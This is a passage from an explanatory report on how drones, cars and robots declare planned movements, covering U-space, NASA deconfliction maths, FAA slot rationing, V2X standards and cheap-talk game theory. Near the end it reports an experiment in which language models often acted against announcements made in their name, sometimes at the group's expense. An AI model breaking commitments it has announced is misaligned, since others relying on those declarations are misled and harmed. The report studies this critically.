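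The European Union published its own rules, called U-space, in 2021. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, lists four mandatory services: identifying drones, informing operators about airspace limits, sharing traffic information and authorising flights. Only authorisation reserves airspace before take-off.

Hardly anyone uses the system yet. Butterworth-Hayes's *Airspace World 2026* (2026) reports that the only fully certified U-space area opened on 1 January 2026 at San Salvo in Italy. EUROCONTROL's *European Network of U-space Stakeholders* (2025) describes it as about 307 square kilometres of mostly sparsely populated land, with a 120-metre height limit. Amazon had already dropped its plan to deliver parcels by drone there, and Avion Tourism's *ENAC launches the first European U-Space* (2025) says the area is for experimental and emergency flights. *U-space implementation in Europe*,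 a spring 2026 review by the consultancy Egis, reports that the European Commission attributes the slow start partly to low demand, slow approvals and complicated risk assessments.

EASA has proposed a lighter version of U-space for quiet airspace. Countries could drop the requirement to resolve conflicts before take-off, and drones would use traffic information to avoid one another in flight, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA issues its proposals to introduce a “U-space light” category*. The option would exclude controlled airspace, cities and complex places such as ports. Comments closed on 12 July 2026, and Unmanned Airspace reported that the change could take effect in 2027.

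FLARM's *EASA proposes U-space Light* welcomes the change, arguing that competing suppliers find it very hard to keep one consistent record of who has reserved what. FLARM makes collision-avoidance equipment, so it stands to gain if drones have to avoid one another in flight. But NASA's tests also suggest that suppliers can get these records wrong, even for their own flights.

### How rarely a drone may go astray

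Resolving conflicts before take-off helps only if drones then keep to their volumes. ASTM estimates that it makes midair collisions about 100 to 1,000 times rarer, depending mainly on how often drones go off-nominal and how many operators take part. Xue, Kuo and colleagues, in *Safety Benefit Analysis of Conformance Monitoring for Situation Awareness in UTM*, a NASA analysis from 2025, ask how rare off-nominal flights must be for this step to be enough on its own. Their answer is

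$$\frac1x\le 2\left(1-\left(1-\frac{R_{\text{target}}}{R_0}\right)^{1/(m(m-1))}\right)$$

Here one flight in *x* goes off-nominal and *m* is the number of flights per hour. $R_0$ is the collision probability without deconfliction, and $R_{\text{target}}$ is the highest acceptable collision probability. With ten flights an hour, an $R_0$ of 10⁻⁴ and a target of 10⁻⁷, at most about one flight in 45,000 may go off-nominal.

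Two steps behind this formula are doubtful. The first concerns the chance that a flight has at least one invalid volume. Xue and colleagues divide a flight into *n* volumes of equal duration. If the drone goes astray during one of them, that volume and all the later ones become invalid, so volume *i* is invalid with probability *i*/(*xn*). They then calculate

$$P(\text{any invalid})=1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1-\frac{i}{xn}\right)\approx\frac1{2x}$$

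A flight has an invalid volume whenever it goes astray, so the correct probability is 1/*x*, or 0.1% if one flight in 1,000 goes astray. The product doesn't equal 1/(2*x*). With ten volumes per flight, it gives 0.55%, while 1/(2*x*) is 0.05%. The product is also the wrong calculation, because it treats the volumes as if each could become invalid independently. If volume 3 is invalid, volumes 4 to 10 must be invalid as well.

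The figure 1/(2*x*) is the average share of volumes that are invalid. A drone that goes astray does so halfway through its flight on average, which makes about half its volumes invalid. But the model requires every volume to be valid, so the correct figure is 1/*x*, the share of flights that go astray. This correction halves the permitted rate to one stray flight in 90,000.

The second doubtful step moves the threshold the other way. Ten flights form 45 pairs, and the formula treats each pair as a separate risk in which either flight could fail. This gives 90 chances of failure, nine for each flight. If flights fail independently, the chance that all ten stay valid is the chance for one flight raised to the power of 10, not 90.

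| Calculation | 10 flights an hour | 50 flights an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 1 in 45,000 | 1 in 1.2 million |
| With 1/*x* for an invalid flight | 1 in 90,000 | 1 in 2.4 million |
| Counting flights instead of pairs | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| Both corrections | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |

The second correction matters more in heavy traffic, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flights. Xue and colleagues' conclusions give a limit of 10⁻⁸, or one flight in 100 million, for 50 flights an hour. That limit doesn't follow from their formula either.

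Even the corrected model is pessimistic in assuming that a single stray drone cancels the benefit of deconfliction for every flight that hour. With ten flights, a stray drone affects only the nine pairs that include it, and the other 36 remain separated. If the risk is spread evenly over the pairs, one stray flight in 2,000 would be acceptable. This limit doesn't depend directly on the number of flights, although $R_0$ rises as traffic increases.

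Any of these limits would take a long time to verify. To be 95% sure that fewer than one flight in 10,000 goes astray, an operator would need about 30,000 flights without one going astray. For a limit of one in 45,000, it would need about 135,000.

The acceptable rate also depends on how many people are below. Xue and colleagues estimate that in the worst case, debris from a collision could cause serious injuries over 72 square metres. That means 72 injuries in a crowd with one person per square metre, but about 0.003 in the countryside. With a target of 1.5 injuries per 100,000 flight hours, only flights over the crowd needed a limit on stray drones.

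When deconfliction before take-off isn't enough, Xue and colleagues suggest adding the service that issues off-nominal volumes. They assume that this service reacts instantly and that the other drones always avoid the stray one. Their model therefore shows when operators need more protection, but not how much a real service would provide. If a real service took ten seconds to react, a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 150 metres in that time.

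### The risk that remains at 95% conformance

These limits seem to clash with the 95% rule. ASTM counts a drone as off-nominal whenever it is outside its volumes, yet the rule allows this for 90 seconds of every 30-minute flight. If every brief excursion counted, almost no fleet could keep to one stray flight in 10,000. The analysis makes sense only if gaps between volumes absorb short excursions and "off-nominal" means a more serious departure from the plan.

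Xue's group had studied these gaps in 2024. F3548-21 requires only that the volumes of two flights don't overlap, so they can be right next to each other. The 95% rule also doesn't specify how far a drone may stray in the remaining 5% of its time. To calculate the risk, Xue and colleagues assumed that drones' positions follow a normal distribution, and compared pairs of volumes that were in use at the same time for 60 seconds:

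| Layout of the two volumes | Gap between them | Collisions per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| At an acute angle | None | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| At an acute angle | 500 feet (about 150 metres) | 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Parallel, side by side | None | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Parallel, side by side | 100 feet (about 30 metres) | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All four arrangements comply with the standard. Parallel volumes without a gap have 35 times the target risk of 10⁻⁷. Adding a 100-foot gap reduces the risk by a factor of about 3,700, to well below the target. These figures assume one encounter per hour of flight, so drones that fly side by side all day would need more room.

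Xue and colleagues therefore propose that the standard also require operators to declare how their drones' positions are distributed, and suppliers to keep enough distance between volumes to meet the safety target. They also want to test the assumed distribution against position data from real flights, because a normal distribution makes large errors extremely rare, while failed sensors or sudden gusts might make them more common.

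### Padding and first-come priority

ASTM wants volumes no larger than the safety target requires, and warns that bigger ones could waste airspace. But the conformance check can't detect oversized volumes, because the 95% requirement is only a minimum.

Padding has some benefit for neighbouring drones. If a precise drone declares twice the width it needs, it will almost never leave its volume, so others can safely fly right up to the edge. In the 2024 study, larger volumes needed larger gaps only because the model assumed that each drone used the full 5% it was allowed outside its volume, so a wide volume meant an imprecise drone.

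Padding declared volumes leaves room for fewer flights. A strip of air one kilometre wide fits 16 parallel lanes of 60 metres each, or 11 with gaps of 30 metres between them. If every operator doubles the width of its lane and keeps the same gaps, only six fit. Xue and colleagues accept that forbidding overlaps will suit only light traffic, even without padding.

First-come priority gives operators more reason to pad their declared volumes, because an operator that files early and declares a wide volume gets more freedom, while later operators have to fly around it. The standard sets no requirements for fair access, though suppliers must log data that could support such requirements later. Regulators could use these logs to compare each drone's declared volumes with the space it used, then penalize the excess, as the interval score penalizes wide time windows.

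### When honest reports cost airlines their place

Airlines once faced a similar problem when reporting delays. When bad weather reduces the number of aircraft that can land at an airport, the FAA runs a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports and gives each one a later landing slot. Until the late 1990s, the FAA assigned these slots using the airlines' latest arrival estimates, so a flight that an airline reported as delayed could be delayed again.

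Suppose a storm halves an airport's landing rate from 9:00. Flights were due at a steady rate, so one due at 10:00 gets a slot at 11:00, and one due at 10:30 gets a slot at 12:00. An airline learns that its 10:00 flight needs a repair and can't arrive before 10:30. If it doesn't report the delay, the flight gets the 11:00 slot and can still use it. If it reports the delay before the FAA assigns the slots, the flight gets the 12:00 slot and lands an hour later than it would have if the airline had said nothing.

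Cancellations had the same problem. An airline that reported one gave up its slot, possibly to a competitor, and got nothing in return. Airlines had good reason to report late or not at all, so slots went unused while other aircraft waited on the ground.

Rationing by schedule removed the penalty. The FAA now assigns slots in the order of the published schedule, regardless of what airlines have reported since. In the example, the flight keeps its 11:00 slot after the airline reports the repair. An airline that cancels a flight also keeps the slot and can use it for another of its flights.

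Sometimes the airline has no other flight that can use the slot in time. A further step called compression then lets another airline use it. Suppose airline A cancels its flight in the 11:00 slot. Its next flight has the 11:20 slot and could arrive no earlier than 11:10. Airline B has a flight in the 11:10 slot that could arrive at 11:00. Compression moves B's flight up to 11:00 and A's up to 11:10, so both airlines gain ten minutes because A reported the cancellation.

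The FAA and the airlines began testing the new system at San Francisco and Newark in January 1998. Data quality improved afterwards, with earlier notice of cancellations and more accurate predictions of departure times. The new incentives probably don't explain all of this, because the airlines also got a new data network and could see the same demand information as the FAA. Rationing by schedule stops an honest report from harming the airline that makes it but, unlike a scoring rule, doesn't reward accuracy directly.

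Drone operators are closer to the airlines' old position. If a drone will be ten minutes late, its operator needs new volumes and may have to fit them around flights others have since declared. The operator therefore has a reason to declare long time windows from the start. Rationing by schedule would be hard to copy because many drone flights have no published schedule. Compression might work better. An operator that released a volume early could get first claim on the next suitable gap, so it too would gain from reporting a change of plan.

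## Declared trajectories between road vehicles

Declarations between cars typically cover only the next five to thirty seconds, and a car may replace them up to ten times a second. They are this short because a car changing lanes has only a few seconds to check for conflicts and the vehicles around it keep changing, whereas a drone's supplier can check a flight before take-off.

### From position to plan

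Cars with suitable radios can already broadcast their position and speed, using Basic Safety Messages in the United States and Cooperative Awareness Messages in Europe. These messages don't show, for example, that a car is about to slow down for an exit.

ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from a European standards body, describes four classes of cooperation. SAE International, which sets standards for vehicles, had defined them earlier:

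- In status-sharing, vehicles report where they are and how they are moving.
- In intent-sharing, they report what they plan to do.
- In agreement-seeking, one vehicle proposes a joint manoeuvre, and the others accept, decline or suggest something else.
- In prescriptive cooperation, an authorised sender such as a police car tells others what to do, though each receiving vehicle still checks the message before acting on it.

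Our warehouse robot's message is intent-sharing. If the second robot asked it to cross five seconds later, the two would be seeking an agreement.

### How two cars agree on a lane change

SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186, defines the messages vehicles use to share and coordinate manoeuvres. In *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues built a version that follows the J3186 framework and tested it in a highway simulation. The car trying to change lanes is called the host, and the car that has to make room is called the remote vehicle.

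| Message | Sender | Purpose | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Any car | Gives its planned path for the next five seconds | At least once a second |
| Request | Host | Asks the remote vehicle to make room, and gives the time by which the host expects to finish | Every 0.1 seconds until an answer comes |
| Response | Remote vehicle | Accepts the request | Every 0.1 seconds until a confirmation comes |
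| Confirmation | Host | Confirms that the host has the response and is carrying out the manoeuvre | Every 0.1 seconds until the manoeuvre ends |

The confirmation does much the same job as a "reservation" message in J3186. A remote vehicle that declines sends its next Intent message early instead of sending a refusal, so that the host learns as soon as possible that the vehicle isn't taking part.

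The host abandons its request if it gets no answer within one second, though it may try again. Once the two cars have agreed, the host has until three seconds after its expected finishing time to finish. Since the plans cover five seconds, the whole process can take at most eight. The researchers chose these limits, and other implementations of J3186 could use different ones. Both cars use the same deadlines, so each can determine when to stop relying on the other if the radio fails.

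In the simulation, radio failures stopped fewer than one attempt in 1,000. Even so, the success rate fell from 62% at 10 vehicles per kilometre per lane to 27% at 25. At the higher density, the remote vehicle was already busy with another manoeuvre in a quarter of cases. In another 43%, the cars reached an agreement, but the traffic didn't develop as the host had expected, and the host couldn't change lanes in time.

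### ETSI's proposal and the state of the standards

ETSI proposes a message in which a car can send up to 16 possible paths, reaching about 30 seconds ahead, each with a cost between −1 and 1. One is the path the car is following now. A positive cost on this path means that the car needs help, and a negative cost means that it is willing to help others. The car can also send lower-cost paths that it would prefer and higher-cost paths that it would accept as a favour.

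Suppose a car stuck behind a lorry assigns a cost of 0.4 to its present path and 0.1 to a path in the next lane. A neighbouring car assigns −0.2 to its own present path and offers to slow down at a cost of −0.1. The lane change would lower the first car's cost by 0.3 and raise the neighbour's by 0.1, so it looks worthwhile, provided both cars use the same scale and report their costs truthfully.

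J3186 offers more ways to describe where a car is going. According to ETSI, a car can declare a box-shaped area of road, a space next to or between other vehicles, or a path. A box with a start and end time is much like a drone's declared volume.

SAE International published J3186 in March 2023, and the British standards body BSI still lists that edition as current. ETSI's standard, TS 103 561, was still at draft version 0.0.9 in January 2025, and *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (January 2026) still called it "ongoing". No finished version seems to have appeared since.

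Sharing a plan is optional in J3186. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues report that ETSI also decided to let cars include a future path as an optional part of their ordinary awareness messages. The specification for those messages has a newer edition, ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Facilities Layer; Cooperative Awareness Service; Release 2* (2026).

Researchers are building working maneuver coordination systems. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025) concerns junctions without traffic lights, and *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (2026) evaluates coordination between ordinary cars, public transport and emergency vehicles.

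### When to send a new plan

If every car sent its full plan ten times a second, the messages could overload the radio channel. If cars sent plans rarely, their neighbours would rely on old ones. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues therefore have a car send a new Intent message when its plan has changed significantly, or when a second has passed since the last message. If "significantly" means by more than 1.5 metres, the car sends when

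$$\max_t\|p_{\text{new}}(t)-p_{\text{sent}}(t)\|>1.5\text{ m}\quad\text{or}\quad t_{\text{now}}-t_{\text{sent}}\ge 1\text{ s}$$

Here $p_{\text{new}}(t)$ is the position the car now plans to have at time *t*, $p_{\text{sent}}(t)$ is the position it gave for that time in its last message, and $t_{\text{sent}}$ is when it sent that message. The car must wait at least 0.1 seconds between messages.

Every lane change passes this threshold, because a typical lane is about 3.5 metres wide. Small changes of speed can too. If a car's planned speed drops by 0.3 metres per second (about 1 km/h), its planned position five seconds ahead moves back by 1.5 metres.

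Dunbar and Murray's limit prevents a vehicle from changing its plan by much, whereas this rule allows any change but requires the car to report it. The rule applies the same threshold whoever is listening, even though a change of two metres matters to a car about to move into the gap but not to one 300 metres behind. A car that broadcasts its plan usually doesn't know who is relying on it, so a fixed threshold is a reasonable compromise.

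### What accurate plans are worth

Host cars often failed to change lanes because they had misjudged the traffic. The 2025 lane-change study by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues showed that shared plans reduce this problem. In that simulation, a car asked for room only if it expected a lane change to help it within five seconds and another car was in the way. It also had to expect the change to be safe and efficient if the other car braked at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then held its new speed.

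A second road, with a stationary vehicle blocking the right lane, gave success rates similar to those on the clear road:

| Vehicles per kilometre per lane | Road | Constant speed assumed | Plans shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Clear | 57.3% | 85.2% |
| 25 | Clear | 41.0% | 79.1% |
| 15 | Stationary vehicle in the right lane | 55.3% | 84.6% |
| 25 | Stationary vehicle in the right lane | 47.3% | 78.9% |

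On the clear road at the lower density, successful coordinated lane changes rose only slightly, from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour, while attempts fell from 7.2 to 5.1. Most of the improvement therefore came from cars no longer requesting lane changes that would have failed. This still helps traffic, because a failed attempt can make another car brake unnecessarily. At the higher density, successes rose from 5.1 to 6.2 per vehicle per hour.

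Some attempts failed even with shared plans, mostly because the forecasts left out events more than 500 metres ahead. The plans were otherwise nearly exact, so the study measures the value of accurate declarations. It provides no evidence on whether real cars would declare their plans honestly or how well calibrated their declarations would be.

The constant-speed forecast is also a crude baseline. A constant-acceleration forecast gave similar results, but a predictor trained on real traffic might close part of the gap. Repeating the simulation with errors in the shared plans would show how large those errors can get before sharing stops helping.

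### Intent as bounds on motion

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Toyota have the sender declare limits instead of a single path. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Sharing in Cooperative Maneuvering*, define a car's intent along the road as its lane together with

$$v(t)\in[\underline v,\overline v],\qquad a(t)\in[\underline a,\overline a],\qquad \hat t\le t\le\hat t+T$$

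Here *v* is speed, *a* is acceleration, $\hat t$ is the time when the car creates the message, and *T* is how far ahead in time the message reaches. For example, a car could declare that for the next eight seconds it will stay in the leftmost lane, drive at 29 to 32 metres per second, and keep its acceleration between −0.7 and 0.9 metres per second squared. A receiver can use this envelope to work out everywhere the car might be. The method also suits human drivers, who have no computed path to send, because a car can take the bounds from how its driver drove in similar situations.

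Suppose a driver wants to join a main road ahead of an approaching car. A conflict occurs if both cars are in the same short stretch of road, the conflict zone, at the same time. A conflict chart sorts the possible combinations of positions and speeds into three regions:

| Region | Can the driver merge ahead without a conflict? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Yes, whatever the approaching car does within its bounds | Merge ahead |
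| Yellow | It depends on how the cars move | Wait |
| Red | No, whatever the approaching car does within its bounds | Wait |

If the merging car is automated, a situation is green as long as the car has at least one safe way to merge, because it can choose that way. If a human is driving, every way that person normally merges has to be safe, so fewer situations are green.

To check whether the situation is green, the receiver computes $T_0$, the time by which the merging car will have left the conflict zone, and $T_1$, the earliest time the approaching car could enter it. The situation is green if $T_0<T_1$. For a human driver, $T_0$ assumes the slowest merge the person normally makes.

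Suppose this takes eight seconds, and the approaching car is 120 metres from the zone, travelling at 13.4 metres per second (about 48 km/h). If the car has declared a top speed of 13.8 metres per second, it needs at least 8.7 seconds to reach the zone, so the driver can go. If it has sent only its position and speed, the receiver has to allow for the car speeding up. If the car accelerated at just 1 metre per second squared, it would arrive after 7.1 seconds, so the driver has to wait.

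Wang and colleagues tested the method with real cars on a closed track. One driver waited in a stationary car 30 metres before the conflict zone while another car approached from 150 metres away at about 13.4 metres per second. A computer warned the waiting driver as soon as it could no longer guarantee a safe merge ahead of the other car. A later warning is better, if it still comes in time, because it gives the driver more time in which to go.

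| Approaching car | Warning with position and speed only | Warning with intent as well |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed with cruise control | 2.7 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Slows down under a human driver | 2.8 seconds | 5.0 seconds |

Intent helped most when the approaching car was going to slow down, which its initial position and speed did not reveal. Drivers who began to merge before the warning never had a conflict. Some who began after it also merged safely, because the computer had allowed for a slower merge than they made.

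In *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles* (2023), Wang, Avedisov and colleagues packed the bounds into 51 bytes, while a list of future road positions took up to 1,231 bytes. On two Michigan highways, larger messages were lost more often. In a simulated merge, the benefit of sharing intent stayed almost the same as long as at least 40% of messages arrived, because each message covers ten seconds.

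Messages that cover more of the future are more useful, at least when they are true. In the 2024 study's simulation of a highway merge, the warning came after 3.1 seconds without intent, 4.3 seconds with intent covering five seconds, and 5.2 seconds with intent covering ten. But the simulation took the bounds from a recording of what the approaching car did next, so every declaration was correct. Real bounds for ten seconds ahead would have to be wider or would fail more often, and either would reduce the gain.

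A car can also declare wider bounds than it needs. If it declares a top speed of 20 metres per second but never exceeds 14, merging drivers have to wait longer than necessary.

### Whether the messages include a probability

ETSI's proposed manoeuvre message has fields for paths, times and costs but not for a probability. ETSI's summary of J3186 doesn't mention one either. Wang's messages contain only bounds, and the conflict chart treats these bounds as certain.

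A probability could be added fairly easily. ETSI's data dictionary, which defines building blocks for its messages, includes a predicted path with an optional envelope, a shape "estimated to contain the real path". ROS's *cam_ts_PathPredicted2 Struct Reference*, which documents software for robots and vehicles, lists a data type that combines such a path with a "confidenceLevel" field. ROS's source file shows that this type comes from ETSI's dictionary.

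A field like this could perhaps hold our robot's 90%. A receiver would need to know whether the figure applies to the whole path or to each point in order to use it, and someone would have to check it against a record of past declarations.

The probability for a speed bound could come from the data used to set the bound. Wang and colleagues based the approaching car's bounds on repeated runs of the same manoeuvre. Under the conformal rule, a car could take the highest speed in 19 comparable runs as its upper limit and declare a 95% probability of staying within it. The receiver could then decide whether a 5% risk is acceptable. It probably isn't for a merge in front of a moving car, so the bounds would need to be based on far more runs.

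### Stale and false declarations

When a car's last intent message expires, the receiver in Wang's system discards the message and assumes the car will do the worst it physically can. This protects against a broken radio, but not against a car that changes its plan while its message is still valid and fails to send a new one.

One car can also drop an agreement while the other still relies on it. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe a remote vehicle that receives none of the host's confirmations and abandons the agreement after one second. The host keeps waiting for a gap until the remote vehicle's next Intent message arrives or the time limit expires. That message may take up to a second, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 33 metres. Lost confirmations were extremely rare in the simulation, but the consequences of one could be serious, so a car that drops an agreement should immediately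 send a message saying so and repeat it.

False declarations are harder to deal with. A digital signature can prove who sent a message, but not that the plan in it is true. ETSI requires receivers to check that messages are plausible, monitor whether other vehicles move as declared, and report misbehaviour to the security system and to the vehicles they are cooperating with. It does not specify how to do this.

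The host can check the remote vehicle's behaviour against what it agreed to do. If the remote vehicle agreed to brake at 2 metres per second squared for one second, it should be travelling about 7 km/h slower afterwards. If its speed hasn't changed, the host should abandon the lane change.

The 1.5-metre rule gives the receiver another way to check a sender. Suppose a car is three metres from where its last message placed it, and the receiver can measure its position to within one metre. The car should have sent a new plan. The message may have been lost, but if nine in ten messages arrive and the car sends at least one a second, the chance of losing three in a row is 1 in 1,000, assuming losses are independent. After three seconds of silence, the receiver has good reason to suspect the sender or its radio.

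A car that sends a false plan could also falsify its reported position to match. The receiver should therefore compare the plan with what its own cameras and radar detect, or with reports from other vehicles. ETSI notes that several independent sources make inconsistencies easier to find.

These tests work only once the sender has departed from its plan, which may be too late for a car that has already started to merge. They also can't distinguish a lie from an unreported change of plan or a poor forecast. A long record would help, but cars change their radio identities regularly to be harder to track. ETSI suggests letting a car keep its identity for a set time so that a change doesn't disrupt a manoeuvre. Other cars would still have only a short record to judge it by. A manufacturer or a trusted authority could keep a longer one.

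### Messages in ordinary language

In *UNCAP* (Bhatt, Siva and colleagues, 2025), cars exchange messages in ordinary language. Each car first broadcasts its position and velocity. A car that needs help then selects the cars within 50 metres that are heading towards its destination. Those cars send it descriptions of what they detect, with a confidence for each object. The receiving car keeps the information that makes it more certain, and a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, chooses the car's action.

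The confidence figures in UNCAP's messages concern what the sender has seen. A car might be 90% sure, for example, that there is a vehicle behind a lorry. The figures don't cover what the sender will do, so the messages don't provide calibrated declarations of future action. The same format could include them by adding a confidence figure to a plan such as "changing lane left in 2 s".

The tests used simulated merges, junctions and city streets. The driving score combines progress, obeying traffic rules and comfort:

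| Version | Driving score | Data sent | Model's confidence in its decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 48.9% | None | 0.43 |
| All cars send text, and the receiver doesn't weigh it | 52.4% | 89 KB | – |
| All cars send text, and the receiver weighs it | 78.8% | 89 KB | 0.44 |
| Selected cars send text, and the receiver weighs it | 80.3% | 33 KB | 0.78 |

Weighting the messages by uncertainty produced most of the improvement in driving. Selecting the senders reduced the data by 63% but raised the score by only 1.5 points. Adding camera images increased the data to 33,600 KB and lowered the score to 69.5%, perhaps because the model confused the different views. The full system also left about four times as much distance between the cars in near misses.

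Bhatt and colleagues report a 61% reduction in decision uncertainty, which matches the rise in confidence from 0.43 to 0.78. This is weak evidence of better judgement. Almost all of the rise came from selecting the senders, which hardly changed how well the cars drove. The confidence score reflects the probability the model assigned to its own answer, and the results do not show that decisions with a confidence of 0.78 are right 78% of the time.

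The method of weighing reports can also be abused. When two cars report the same object, the receiver adopts the more confident report. Bhatt and colleagues calibrate the confidence figures with conformal prediction, which can correct a detector's unintentional overconfidence. But a car that always sent 99% would override more careful cars.

Each decision takes about 1.5 seconds, most of it spent running the model. Molina-Masegosa's host waits only one second for an answer, so a car that planned this way would need a longer time limit or faster software for the negotiation.

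## When costless announcements can be believed

The warehouse robot loses nothing by sending its message, and the message doesn't force it to cross. Economists call this cheap talk. The second robot may still have good reason to believe the message, depending on what the first robot stands to gain from being believed.

### How much a biased sender can say

Crawford and Sobel set out the standard model of cheap talk in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows a fact and sends a message about it, and a receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. If they want the same action, the sender can tell the truth. If they want slightly different actions, the receiver can no longer believe precise messages but can still believe rough ones.

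Suppose our robot knows when it will clear the junction, while the second robot knows only that any time from 0 to 60 seconds is equally likely. The second robot wants to arrive at exactly that moment. Our robot wants it to arrive six seconds later, to have some extra room. Each robot's loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual arrival time and the one it wants. If the second robot believed exact announced times, our robot would add six seconds to each. The second robot would learn to subtract six, and our robot would then have a reason to add twelve.

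In an equilibrium, neither robot would gain by changing only its own behaviour. The most informative equilibrium here has only two messages, "before 18 seconds" and "after 18 seconds". The second robot responds by arriving at 9 or 39 seconds, the middle of the announced range. If our robot will clear the junction at exactly 18 seconds, it wants the other to arrive at 24 seconds, which is equally far from 9 and 39. It prefers to say "before" if it will clear earlier and "after" if it will clear later, so it has no reason to lie.

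With a bias of one second, the sender can credibly use up to five messages. With a bias of 15 seconds or more, the second robot can learn nothing from them. A biased sender may therefore be unable to credibly declare anything more precise than a wide envelope, even if it knows the exact time.

### Two tests of an announced action

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender reports a fact it can't change, whereas a robot that announces an action can still do something else. In *Cheap Talk* (1996), Farrell and Rabin describe two tests for such announcements. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to do what it announced. It is self-signalling if the speaker would want to be believed only when it means to do it.

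A payoff table shows how these tests work. Each row is a choice by our robot and each column a choice by the other robot. The first number in each cell is our robot's gain and the second is the other's. Here, two robots meet head-on in an aisle:

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Ours keeps left | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ours keeps right | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a game of pure coordination with two equilibria, one where both robots keep left and one where both keep right. "I will keep left" is self-committing, because if the other robot believes it and keeps left, our robot does best by keeping left too. It is also self-signalling, because if our robot meant to keep right, it would want the other to expect that. The other robot can safely believe the message, though the theory doesn't guarantee that it will. There is also an equilibrium in which the other robot ignores all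 messages, since our robot then has no reason to make them informative.

The next game is called a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can catch hares alone. In our warehouse, moving a heavy pallet takes two robots. Either robot can fetch boxes from a shelf instead, but they get in each other's way if both do.

| | Other goes to the pallet | Other fetches boxes |
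|---|---|---|
| Ours goes to the pallet | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| Ours fetches boxes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

"I will go to the pallet" is self-committing because, if the other robot believes it, our robot gains 5 by going and only 3 by fetching boxes. But it isn't self-signalling, because our robot wants the other to go to the pallet even when it plans to fetch boxes itself. Our robot then has the shelf to itself and gains 3 instead of 1. Aumann (1990) used a game of this kind in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* to argue that the players learn nothing new from an agreement to cooperate, because each would propose it whatever they planned to do.

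Aumann's argument is strongest if our robot has already decided what to do. If it can instead still choose after sending the message, and expects the other robot to believe it, it will want to go to the pallet. Farrell and Rabin accepted that Aumann had a point but suspected talking would still help the hunters. The result also depends on the payoffs. If two robots at the shelf helped each other and gained 3 each, while a robot there alone gained 1, the announcement would pass both tests.

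If the other robot thinks our robot will go to the pallet with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 5*p* from going too and 1 + 2*p* from fetching boxes. Going is better whenever *p* is above one third, so the other robot doesn't need to be certain that ours will go.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by being selfish, whatever the other does. Suppose two companies' robots share a charging bay, and each can take a short charge or hog the bay:

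| | Other takes a short charge | Other hogs the bay |
|---|---|---|
| Ours takes a short charge | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ours hogs the bay | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

"I will take a short charge" fails both tests. If the other robot believes it and takes a short charge, our robot gains 5 by hogging the bay and only 3 by keeping its word. Our robot also benefits from being believed whatever it plans to do.

At the junction, "I will cross" usually passes both tests. Once the other robot is waiting, ours does best to cross. If ours meant to wait, it would want the other to go first, so it would have no reason to say "I will cross". But the company that wanted rivals to stay out of the junction as often as possible would send that message whether or not its robot was going to cross, so its announcement isn't self-signalling. Both tests assume the robots meet only once. If they will meet again, reputation can give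 them another reason to do what they announce.

### Announcements assigned to the models

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in one-off games with three to five players. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B. Each model received a prompt that explained the game and listed what it and the other players had publicly announced, and then made its actual choice. On average, the models' choices differed from their own announcements in 56.6% of cases, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

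The models hadn't made any of the promises that the paper calls broken. The researchers went through every possible combination of announcements and assigned the model its announcement each time, however foolish it was. In the Weakest Link game, for example, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5, and earns three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice its own. Suppose the prompt tells the model that it announced 5 and that the lowest announcement was 2. If everyone else does as announced, the model loses 4 points by choosing 5 but gains 2 by choosing 2, and nobody else is worse off.

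The models deviated in 72.9% of the cases where they could gain without hurting the group, and in 38.4% of the cases where they could gain at the group's expense.

An agent that ignored its assigned announcement would deviate half the time in the three games with two options and five sixths of the time in the three games with six options, which averages 66.7%. The average model deviated less often, at 56.6%. GPT-5-mini deviated at the same rates as an agent that ignored its announcement in every game, so it may have ignored its own.

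The experiment therefore measures whether a model will act on a commitment that someone else announced in its name. It doesn't measure honesty, because the models had no plans of their own when the announcements were made. The results are still relevant when an engineer replaces the robot's driving model, since the new model also inherits declarations it didn't make. An operator can't assume that a model will honour these just because the prompt mentions them. But the models in the experiment couldn't withdraw an announcement, and a real robot should be able to.

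A model that writes its own announcement can choose one it wants to keep. So, contrary to what Shi and colleagues argue, deviating from assigned announcements doesn't imply that a model would probably deviate from its own.

Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that models gave for 20,428 deviations from their announcements. For most models, the majority of these explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking an announcement. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models were mostly pursuing payoffs without reflection, not deliberately deceiving. But the prompt asked for only brief reasoning, so a model may have considered the announcement without mentioning it.

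### Announcements the models wrote themselves

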